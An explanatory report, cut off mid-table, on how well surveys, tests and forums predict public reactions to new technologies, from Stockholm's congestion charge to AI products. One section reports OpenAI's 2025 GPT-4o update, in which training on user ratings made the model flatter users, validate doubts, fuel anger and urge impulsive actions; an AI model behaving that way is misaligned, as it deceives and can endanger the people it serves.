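At any one time, self-interest and belief in the benefits were both good predictors of who supported the charge, but they didn't predict that support would rise in every group. The equation that explained 91.4% of the variance in attitudes to AI could have the same weakness. It might predict perfectly which of 100 applications people like best today, but fail to predict that people will like all of them better in two years.

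Living with the congestion charge seems to have changed attitudes in Stockholm. A comparison with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, found that attitudes there were similar to Stockholm's before the trial, and that only Stockholm's experience of the charge could explain the later difference. But that experience included four years of news coverage and a change of government, which could also have affected attitudes.

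Once the trial of Stockholm's congestion charge began, the share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42%, while the negative share fell from 39% to 22%. In *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues saw no dramatic change in negative coverage and attributed the increase in positive articles to a shift away from neutral ones. They also found that newspapers and the public became more positive at the same time, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

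Politics probably contributed to the later rise in support. The parties that had opposed the charge won power in September 2006, respected the referendum and negotiated a deal that set the revenue aside for a new bypass. After that, no large party had a reason to campaign against the charge, and drivers stood to benefit from the money they paid.

People may also dislike change because they tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Before the trial, drivers compared the money they would lose with the time they would gain. Once they were used to paying, abolishing the charge would have meant losing that time. They could therefore reasonably oppose the charge in 2005 and also oppose scrapping it in 2007.

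Eliasson's preferred explanation is that people stopped linking the charge to a moral fight about cars, taxes and a broken promise, and came to see it as ordinary traffic management. He admits this is partly speculation. The surveys provide stronger evidence against the simple explanations than for his.

The experience of two British cities suggests that Stockholm was not an exception. Opposition to London's congestion charge largely faded after the charge began, according to Transport & Environment. Edinburgh held a vote before introducing a charge, and voters clearly rejected it. Stockholm's charge would probably have lost too if the city had voted in the autumn of 2005.

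### Contact-tracing apps

Early in the Covid pandemic, several governments planned phone apps that would warn people who had been close to someone infected. For *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the Netherlands in mid-April 2020, before the government had decided what its app would do. The sample matched the population aged 15 and over in sex, age and education.

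The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people saw 14 screens and on each chose one of two imagined apps or neither. The apps varied in features such as who would receive a warning, whether users would get a test and whether they would earn up to €10 a month. From these choices, the researchers predicted that 64.1% of people would adopt the most realistic version, above the government's target of 60%. Predicted adoption ranged only from 59.3% for the worst possible app to 65.7% for the best.

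The survey also asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I would use a contact tracing app if it becomes available". Only 43.1% agreed, while 27.8% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

About a third of the Dutch population had downloaded the real app roughly a year after its launch, according to *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App*. The conjoint experiment had therefore predicted nearly twice the actual uptake, while the estimate from the plain question was about 10 percentage points too high. Both errors are a little smaller than they look, because the download figure is a share of the whole population, including children. But downloading the app did not always mean using it as intended, since only 45% of users stayed at home after a warning.

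The plain question probably did better because people can choose an app in an experiment without wanting to use it. Of the 460 people who chose an app every time, only 307 agreed that they would use one. Some of the imagined apps also offered benefits that the real app lacked, such as letting users attend larger gatherings. Dutch authorities had said they would not use the real app to control access to public places.

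The survey was better at predicting who would be reluctant. It predicted adoption of 79.4% among people under 35 and 45.6% among those aged 75 or over, and actual adoption was low among the oldest.

Surveys in other countries also overestimated how many people would install a contact-tracing app, but by very different amounts. *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices* cites a study covering France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, in which 74.8% of people said they would install or keep one. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* reports that 49% of eligible people with a suitable phone downloaded the British app. Downloads reached 32–45% of the population in Germany, Switzerland and Finland, but only 15–19% in Spain, Italy and France. A forecaster who cut stated willingness by a third, based on the British case,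 would still have predicted far too many downloads in France.

Some of the difference may come from decisions governments made after the surveys. The British and German apps had extra features, such as local risk levels or a link for booking a test. The Dutch health ministry left such features out, soon stopped promoting its app, and developed a separate one for vaccination and test certificates.

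The Dutch figures can't show whether people changed their minds. Some may have sincerely said yes in April, then lost interest as the pandemic went on. Others may never have been likely to install an app. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have had to ask the same people again just before the launch. Stockholm is better evidence about changing attitudes, while the apps are more useful for showing that people's stated willingness to use a technology is a poor predictor of whether they will use it.

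### When opposition hardens

Opposition to a technology can also grow after its launch. Americans' impression of Waymo, for example, got worse during 2026 as its service spread. A company therefore can't conclude from the Stockholm surveys that people will get used to its product if it launches and waits.

Psychologists say that people *moralise* a technology when they come to see it as a matter of right and wrong, rather than of costs and benefits. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, measured this in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralised as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, both of which have long faced moral opposition. Moralising surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, whereas in Stockholm the moral argument died down. However, headline writers may not judge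 AI as the public does.

The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. In an early version of the paper, this was true of most opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not of most opponents of the fourth application, presumably chatbots, which people are more likely to have used than the others.

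Someone who moralised one application, such as AI art, was likely to moralise the others. This is compatible with the survey of 100 applications, where people judged each one by its own qualities. People can agree that a robot nanny is worse than a navigation app even if some of them are much more hostile to AI in general than others.

In a later study, some of the same people did a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Each additional standard deviation in a person's moralisation score was associated with 42% lower AI use. The task took place up to 573 days after the earlier survey, so the scores measured something fairly lasting.

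*Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) stresses in its introduction that these opponents are a minority. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports an early 2025 poll in which 1,000 adults rated how moral AI is from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). The largest group, 39%, chose the exact middle. Another 36% chose a lower number, but only 8% chose 1. The average rating of a company's product could therefore improve after launch while a small group remains firmly opposed.

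### Whether refusing to change is also hypothetical

When researchers ask opponents of AI whether they would still object if it proved beneficial, the opponents have to imagine evidence they haven't seen, accept that it is sound and then predict their own reaction.

People in Stockholm were bad at predicting how the congestion charge would change their driving. Car owners' answers, both before and during the trial, implied that they would cut their trips across the charging boundary by 5–10%, but private trips fell by about 30%. People were also bad at recalling changes in their own opinions. In the spring of 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but when the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so.

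The share of people in Stockholm who would "certainly" vote no fell from 46% to 14% in six years, even though opponents had made strongly moral arguments about unfairness and betrayed voters. Each survey sampled different people, and someone can be certain of their vote without saying that no evidence could change it. Still, many people who were sure of their opposition must have stopped being sure.

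An objection of principle may also rest on a practical worry. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* notes that people who say synthetic biology is "playing God" often mention specific risks when researchers press them. If those risks are the real reason for their objection, evidence of safety might win some of them over. But they may have thought of the risks to justify a feeling they already had, in which case the evidence would do little to change their minds.

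The grading task is the best reason to take the refusals seriously, because people with stronger moral objections gave up a real benefit. It doesn't show that they would keep objecting if given proof, because they weren't given any. Researchers could test this by finding people who say they will never change their minds about a product and asking them again after it has been in use for two years. Until someone does, a firm should treat a stated refusal as a sign of how strongly a person objects now and be cautious about using it to predict their later views.

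### How well experts forecast changes in attitudes

Social scientists don't have a good record of predicting how opinion will change, so a firm that asks them may not get a reliable forecast. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran during the pandemic. Teams received more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and bias by race and gender. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. That November, 120 teams forecast six months using newer data.

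The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple rules. One predicted the historical average, another let the latest figure drift at random as it had in the past, and the third extended a straight line through earlier data. The social scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They were no more accurate than 802 members of the public on eight of the 12 measures.

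Teams made more accurate forecasts if they used past data, kept their statistical models simple, had published on the subject or entered forecasting competitions before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. New data improved forecasts a lot, but experience of the first tournament added little, since teams that updated their earlier forecasts did no better than newcomers.

The first year of the pandemic was an unusually hard time to forecast, and none of the measures concerned a new technology. A product launch may be even harder to forecast, because a new product has no past data. Simple rules can fail badly even when past data exist. In Stockholm, a forecaster who assumed no change after the autumn of 2005 would have predicted 34% support for the congestion charge in December 2007, and one who extended the falling trend would have predicted about 14%. Actual support was 65%.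 A forecaster who knew that attitudes in Norway and London had improved after similar charges began would at least have predicted the right direction.

One group has tried to forecast moral opinion from the arguments behind it. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, assume that an opinion gains ground if people can defend it with arguments that nearly everyone accepts, such as harm and fairness. To measure this, they show people a list of such arguments and ask which ones support each side. For each argument, they take the share of people who ticked it for the opinion and subtract the share who ticked it against. The average of these differences is the opinion's *argument advantage*, which runs from −1 to 1. The forecast is then

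logit(future support) = logit(current support) + 0.24 × argument advantage × years

where logit(y) is the natural logarithm of y ÷ (1 − y), which keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%. Suppose 40% of residents support delivery robots, and the argument advantage of that opinion is −0.2 because the arguments about harm and fairness mostly favour the other side. The equation predicts that support will fall to 37% after three years and 29% after ten.

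The method worked well on past data. When the researchers used figures up to 2010 to predict 63 opinions in 2018, the typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. Its advantage was smaller over shorter periods, and it did no better than extending past trends when predicting 2018 from figures up to 2016. The researchers also published predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030, which are a harder test because the results did not yet exist. The method's main attraction for a firm is that it needs no past data about the product.

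The theory can't account for a change as fast as Stockholm's. For support to rise from 34% to 65% in about two years, the argument advantage would have to be more than 2, but its highest possible value is 1. The researchers say their theory leaves out single events, which would include a launch.

### Signs to look for before launch

No one has tested a set of warning signs across many launches, so a firm has to infer them from a few cases.

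Attitudes are more likely to soften after launch if many people are unsure, or if they object because they expect problems that may not occur. Before the Stockholm trial, people expected crowded public transport, jammed ring roads and technical failures, but these problems mostly didn't appear. Attitudes are also more likely to soften if opponents can later share the benefits, as Stockholm's opposition parties did with the road money.

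Falling support just before launch doesn't reliably predict lasting opposition. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge was lowest in the last survey before the trial, after months of heated argument. Eliasson cites a similar pattern elsewhere, in which people like the general idea, dislike the details, and come to support the system once it works. A firm that surveys residents only in the final weeks before launch may therefore measure support at its lowest.

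Opposition is more likely to harden if people object to the product's purpose, since a smooth launch won't address that objection. A resident who fears that delivery robots will constantly run into people may relax after a year with few collisions, but one who thinks companies shouldn't use public pavements for profit will have watched them do so all year. Opposition may also harden if the feared problem keeps happening to the same people. Most residents could get used to the robots within months, while a wheelchair user who meets one on the ramp every week would have more reason to object each time.

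## How companies and public bodies test reactions before launch

Besides vignette surveys, companies and public bodies use the methods in this table to look for problems before a launch.

| Method | Who takes part | What they see | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept or advertisement test | A consumer panel | A product idea or a finished advertisement | Whether to make it or broadcast it |
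| Expert testing | Staff or outside specialists | The working product | Whether to release it or fix it first |
| Trial on a small share of users (an *A/B test*) | Some existing users | The new version, while everyone else keeps the old one | Whether to release it to everyone |
| Public-input survey | A sample of the public | Examples of behaviour, or proposed rules | What the rules should be |
| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | A written proposal | Whether to adopt or change it |
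| Deliberative forum | A sample of the public | Briefing material, experts and each other's arguments | What the rules or policy should be |

Outsiders seldom see the results of these tests. Companies have little reason to publish them, and there are few government examples to learn from. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found "only limited guidance and practical case studies" on whether the public accepts statistical models.

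Outsiders mostly hear about tests that failed. If a test persuades a company to drop a product, there is no launch to write about, and few companies publicly explain why a launch went smoothly. The best-known cases can therefore show how a test misses something, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode step by step.

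OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

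OpenAI then ran the model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, to test its maths, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Other staff checked for safety problems, mostly harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used it.

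OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

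OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, it had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

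Thumbs-ups predicted the complaints poorly, partly because OpenAI had already used them in training. If training favours answers that get a thumbs-up, a later count of thumbs-ups mostly measures whether the training worked.

The person who presses the feedback button is also the one being flattered. When ChatGPT calls someone's business plan brilliant, that person sees one pleasant answer. They can't see that it praised everyone else's plan too, or that it encouraged a stranger to do something reckless, and they may not find out for months that their plan was bad. People who read many such conversations online can see the pattern, and they aren't being flattered themselves.

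Average ratings can also rise when an update causes rare but serious harm. As an invented example, suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-ups from 80% to 84% in 99% of conversations, and in the other 1% it encourages somebody to do something dangerous. Even if all of those people pressed thumbs-down, the overall share would be 0.99 × 84%, or about 83%, and the update would still look like an improvement. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation, that 1% would be 5 million conversations a week.

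In hindsight, OpenAI thinks it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. But their unease is a useful warning only if they feel it less often about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI's account includes no figures on that. Not testing for flattery was a clearer mistake, because OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

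The company promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to add a testing phase before some releases, in which users could volunteer to give feedback.

### "Dear Sydney"

In "Dear Sydney", Google's advertisement for the 2024 Olympics, a father asks the company's chatbot, Gemini, to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) reports that many people were disgusted that a father would use AI for something as heartfelt as a child's letter. Google dropped the advertisement from its Olympics rotation about a week after it first aired. By then, the company had spent an estimated $2.7 million showing it on television, according to Marketing Brew's *Google’s “Dear Sydney” ad was a misstep*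 (2024).

Axios' *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter* quotes Google's statement that "the ad tested well before airing". Google didn't say who had watched the ad or what they had answered, so several things could explain why it still drew a backlash. Google might have tested it on an unusual group of people, or said it "tested well" to save face. The test might have been right about most viewers, with the backlash coming from a smaller group. It might have measured whether people enjoyed the ad, but not what they thought of using AI this way. Or viewers might have liked the ad until critics gave them a reason not to.

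The most useful evidence comes from System1, a company that tests advertisements, which showed "Dear Sydney" to a panel drawn from the general public after the controversy had begun. *Google's Controversial AI Ad* (2024) reports a score of 4.4 stars out of a possible 5.9, which System1 considers good. An ordinary panel evidently liked the advertisement, so Google's statement is believable without assuming an unusual sample. The score also makes it unlikely that the critics had turned most viewers against the advertisement, although some of the panel may not have heard the criticism.

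System1 also tracked the panel's emotions from moment to moment. Happiness rose steadily while the father talked about his daughter and her hero, and peaked just before Gemini appeared. Anger and sadness then gradually appeared, though they never became the main emotions. People liked the story despite the AI, and the overall score did not reflect their discomfort. Similarly, Stephanie Spicer, who runs an advertising agency, told Marketing Brew she thought it was a good advertisement for anyone who took it "at face value" and didn't consider the moral implications.

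The public evidence best fits a combination of two explanations. Google's test probably measured how much people enjoyed a touching story, and most people did enjoy it. A smaller number objected strongly to what the father was doing, much as a few strong objectors could cause most of the complaints about a delivery robot. This is partly a guess, because nobody has counted the objectors, and System1 sells this kind of test and so has an interest in showing that panels accurately reflect ordinary viewers' reactions.

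System1's audience gave only 2 stars to Apple's "Crush", in which a hydraulic press flattens musical instruments and paint cans to reveal an iPad. Apple apologised for the advertisement. A panel could have warned Apple that viewers would dislike it, but not that its message about replacing human creativity would upset critics, because viewers didn't notice that message. An Adobe advertisement in which a girl designs a birthday invitation with AI got 5 stars and, by System1's account, no bad publicity.

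Judged only by star rating, Google's advertisement was much closer to Adobe's than to Apple's. System1 thinks Google's and Adobe's advertisements differ because Adobe's AI helps the girl do something herself, while Gemini does the child's job for her. Three advertisements are too few to establish that, but an experiment could. Google could have compared its advertisement with a version in which the girl writes the letter and Gemini suggests a word or two, and asked viewers what they thought of the father as well as how they felt.

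### England's exam grades

When the British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of Covid, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. Teachers would estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model would then adjust the grades, relying heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

Ofqual consulted the public on its proposals for two weeks that April. Its analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), covers 12,623 responses. Parents and carers sent 4,325 of them and teachers 3,849, but only 943 came from pupils in Year 11 or above, the year groups most likely to need the grades. Ofqual warned that the responses might not be representative because respondents had chosen to take part. The table leaves out those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

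| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect teachers' estimated grades and rankings | 82% | 8% |
| The aims of adjusting grades statistically | 89% | 5% |
| Emphasising schools' past results is likely to be fairest | 54% | 33% |
| Ignore whether a school's results have been rising or falling | 45% | 27% |
| Leave teachers' rankings uncorrected for possible bias | 64% | 17% |

Support fell from 89% for the aims to 54% for the method. The aims included giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved, which is hard to oppose. The question about past results made it easier to see who might lose. One teacher worried about pupils being "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors". An exam body that supported the method warned that a gap between teachers' estimates and the final grades could cause "public criticism, and a lack of public confidence".

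Students received their A-level grades, which many needed for university, on 13 August. According to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*, the process had lowered nearly 40% of the grades. Students protested, and on 17 August the government announced that they could have their teachers' estimates wherever these were higher.

The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) records how Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the failure to MPs. He asked them to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The model in effect had to assign those 200 Bs without an exam.

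Before the results, all 1,000 students could reasonably agree that about 800 of them should get an A. Afterwards, 200 had a B, and each could say that they would probably have got an A. A student who does badly in an exam has had the chance to do well. Taylor said the process felt unfair because these students had no such agency. People can therefore approve of a rule when they know only how many will lose, and reject its results when they learn who has lost, without being inconsistent or changing their values.

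The episode is an imperfect test of whether approval of a rule predicts approval of its results. Nobody asked the same people the same questions again in August, and many of the protesters had probably never answered the consultation. Someone who agreed that the method was "likely to be fairest" may have thought it only the least bad option. People also couldn't know in April exactly how the model would work. For instance, it gave more weight to teachers' estimates in small classes, which helped private schools, although Taylor said that adjusting the grades had reduced private schools' advantage overall.

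Even so, a forecaster who predicted from the 54% that the public would accept the grades would have been badly wrong. They would have done better to note that a third of respondents disagreed and to read those respondents' comments.

The Office for Statistics Regulation found that officials had made a similar mistake across the UK. All four nations used statistical models to calculate grades, then replaced the results with grades based on teachers' estimates. Where officials tested whether people would accept the models, they mostly asked about how grades would be calculated, not how individuals would be affected. The regulator thought it was predictable that the media would focus on students whose grades were far from their teachers' predictions.

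Ofqual's extensive testing of its model focused on accuracy. Ofqual compared 11 or 12 approaches and checked how different groups of students would fare. An MP asked why it hadn't used the two months before results day to find and fix the strangest cases. Taylor replied that Ofqual had looked at them but was relying on appeals, because lawyers had advised against extra rules that would involve arbitrary judgments. Analyses by regulators across the UK showed that gaps between groups of students had not widened, yet many people believed the models had disadvantaged poorer students. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers that belief a key cause of the public anger.

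England also had a warning from Scotland, where students received their grades earlier and public anger led to a change of policy before England published its results. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that people in Scotland had initially objected that the process penalised disadvantaged communities, and that Ofqual was confident its own approach did not. That may have been true, but people in England reacted in much the same way. The Scottish reaction was better evidence about English opinion than the consultation or the accuracy tests.

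The BBC's *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reported Taylor's testimony that Ofqual had told ministers from the start how hard it would be to win public support. The government had few good options during the pandemic and went ahead, so even an accurate forecast might not have stopped the launch.

### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have started to ask the public about their products' behaviour, mostly to help choose rules rather than to predict reactions. In February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and its models' behaviour.

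A larger effort, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, read requests that someone might make to a chatbot on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the Model Spec changes proposed in response to these disagreements, deferred others and rejected the rest.

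The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the public would approve of ChatGPT's behavior. Like the Moral Machine's forced choices, the rankings couldn't show whether people disliked all the options. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests. Participants judged each reply separately, without considering what might happen if a chatbot gave millions of people the same political argument. OpenAI didn't ask them afterward whether they liked the rule changes it had drawn from their answers, so the survey couldn't compare people's views of the rules with their views of the results, a comparison that went badly for Ofqual.

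A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did test a prediction. The same participants had rated criteria for a good reply to each request and written some of their own, for example that the reply should give both sides of an argument. *CoVal* turned these criteria into a way to score any reply, then asked 982 people, including 297 new participants, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests.

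When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As with the ratings of AI uses, averages were easier to predict than individual answers, and the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking.

Few published studies have checked whether public input predicts later judgments, and the result of this one is modestly encouraging. But its participants were choosing between replies on a screen, and the flattering version of GPT-4o also did well with the users who tried it.

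Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has also let the public write rules for a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered principles from a representative sample of American adults and compiled them into a "constitution", a list used to train a model. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's standard constitution, then compared the two. The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles from the public, but not how the public will react to that model.

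The company's more recent projects are closer to opinion research. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a project from December 2025 in which nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries discussed their hopes and fears about AI with an automated interviewer. Because all of them already used Claude, the results can't represent people who don't use it. For the Anthropic Public Record, published in June 2026, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov, including people who don't use AI. It plans to repeat the survey regularly to track how attitudes change as AI improves and spreads. The results could eventually be used to check forecasts, as the surveys in Stockholm were.

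Anthropic states in general terms in *Societal Impacts* that it uses its research on people's experiences to change Claude's behaviour and design new tests. In May 2026 it wrote that it was also talking to philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hoped that these conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution and training. Their advice may well help Anthropic choose better values, but philosophers and clergy would be an odd sample for predicting public opinion.

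### Forums where people deliberate

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses *deliberative polling* to find out what people think about a subject once they are informed. It recruits a sample of the public, gives them balanced briefing material, and has them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead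 of guessing them.

These findings could help a company decide which safeguards to build. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes the forum as a way to understand what people expect, but names no product that Meta changed as a result. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, Meta had earlier worked with the lab on a 1,545-participant forum about generative AI. The lab planned another industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

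Public bodies can use similar methods to write policy. In 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, asked 40 randomly selected residents how local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Like the industry forum, the assembly was meant to guide decisions, and a sample of 40 would be far too small to forecast county opinion.

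A bigger sample wouldn't fully solve that problem, because deliberation changes the people who take part. By the end of a forum, participants have read the briefing, questioned experts and heard why an approval step makes an agent safer. Most people who hear about an agent's expensive mistake will have done none of this, so a company could win over a forum and still face a public backlash.

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups. People who answer the same questions without deliberating are more like the public on launch day, so a company that wants a forecast should start with their answers. The difference between their answers and the forum's estimates how much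 opinion could shift if the company explained itself and people had time to listen.

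## Ways to make the forecast more accurate

The cheapest way to improve a forecast may be to ask respondents what other people think, as well as what they think themselves. People know something about their neighbours' opinions, but an ordinary survey asks only for their own.

### Asking what other people will think

Pollsters usually ask people whom they will vote for, but some also ask who will win. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared the two questions using American surveys that asked the same people both, typically a month before a presidential election. In 345 state contests between 1952 and 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win the state did so 80.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the candidate most intended to vote for. When the two questions pointed to different winners, the expectation question was right about three quarters of the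 time.

Asking voters who they expect to win may improve election forecasts because people know how their friends and family plan to vote. Respondents answered as if each had polled twenty friends, which also makes the question useful when a sample is unrepresentative. Graefe (2014), in *Asking voters who they think will win*, found that forecasts based on these expectations were on average more accurate than four established methods in presidential elections from 1988 to 2012.

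The delivery firm would probably gain less from the expectation question. The state samples averaged only 38 people, so chance could easily put the wrong candidate ahead in a poll of intentions. The national samples averaged more than 1,200, and the expectation question correctly predicted the winner in 12 of 15 elections, compared with 11 for the intention question. A firm that surveys 1,028 residents has already removed much of the chance error. The expectation question also works best when people are engaged enough to know what their friends think, and few residents will have discussed delivery robots before the launch.

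Guesses about others can be biased too. *Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?* describes an experiment in which marketing students bid for ten products and then guessed the median bid. On average, their guesses were 40% too high. *The Psychologist* reports a similar pattern for unpleasant things: people thought others would pay more to avoid them than they themselves would. If moral disapproval works the same way, residents will overestimate the outrage.

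Votes and prices aren't moral judgments, so these results don't show that the question would improve a forecast of moral judgment. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, came closer to testing this when they asked 457 professional ethicists how morally acceptable a driver's conduct was for them personally and for society. The two answers were highly correlated (above 0.88), so the second added little information. But the ethicists may not have read "for society" as a request to predict what other people think, and the study didn't measure society's view, so it couldn't test whether their answers matched it.

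After giving their own rating, respondents could estimate how many out of 100 adults in the city would find the incident completely unacceptable. Adding this question costs almost nothing, and it focuses on strong objectors, who matter more for backlash than the average rating does. The firm should keep the two sets of answers separate until it can compare them with actual launches.

### Showing people what the public will see

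Most people who learn about a blocked ramp will do so from a shaky video or a headline, perhaps with the woman's name, followed by a statement from the firm. The firm can mock up these materials and vary them at random, so that some respondents read about "a woman" and others about a named person, and only half see the statement. The firm should label the materials as invented, because a convincing fake could spread.

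Whether people read a scenario or watch it can make a large difference to how they judge it. In the study of ethicists, some participants read two short driving stories and others watched computer-generated clips of the same events. The table shows how much each change in a story raised or lowered its moral acceptability on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
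| A driver of good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying a traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a minor one | +1.97 | +0.13 |

A forecaster using the text would have concluded that the collision mattered most and that people preferred the driver to break the rule, while one using the video would have concluded that character mattered most and the collision hardly at all.

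However, the text result is odd, because the philosophers in the earlier survey also read the stories as text, in slightly different wording, and rated the parent more favourably for stopping at the yellow light. The new group of readers or the new wording may explain part of the reversal. Viewers may also have reacted to how the animators made the abusive parent look and sound. It is safest for a firm not to assume that an effect measured in text will be the same size in a video.

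Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 204 students either drawings or animations of driverless cars, and asked how relevant considerations such as physical harm were to what the car should do. The two groups' average ratings differed by at most about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Students who saw animations were less likely to recognise a low-risk scene as low-risk (50% against 60%), so a clip of the blocked ramp might look more dangerous than a description of it. But the researchers tested the two groups about a year apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

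Studies of virtual reality disagree even more. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) found that people made very similar decisions about traffic dilemmas in text and in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, lists gaps between the two that vary widely in size. One of the largest is in *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), where 10% of people endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge in a survey and 63.3% pushed him in virtual reality. The survey asked for a judgment while the simulation required an act, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. In another study in the review, 82% of people in virtual reality diverted a trolley, compared with 77% of those who read about it.

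A more realistic setting may not help if the story was already believable. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, found that setting a medical dilemma in the pandemic made no difference to people's answers. Respondents were more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the proposed action seemed likely to work. So checking that respondents believe a robot could block the ramp for two minutes might help the firm more than adding local detail.

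The most useful comparison for the delivery firm involved a four-legged robot that needed somebody to open a door. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, filmed the robot from a pedestrian's point of view and showed the clips to 385 people online. Another 26 people then met it at the same door. The robot waited in silence in one version, and in another it turned its head towards the person and asked for help.

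| | Video | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, silent robot (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.43 |
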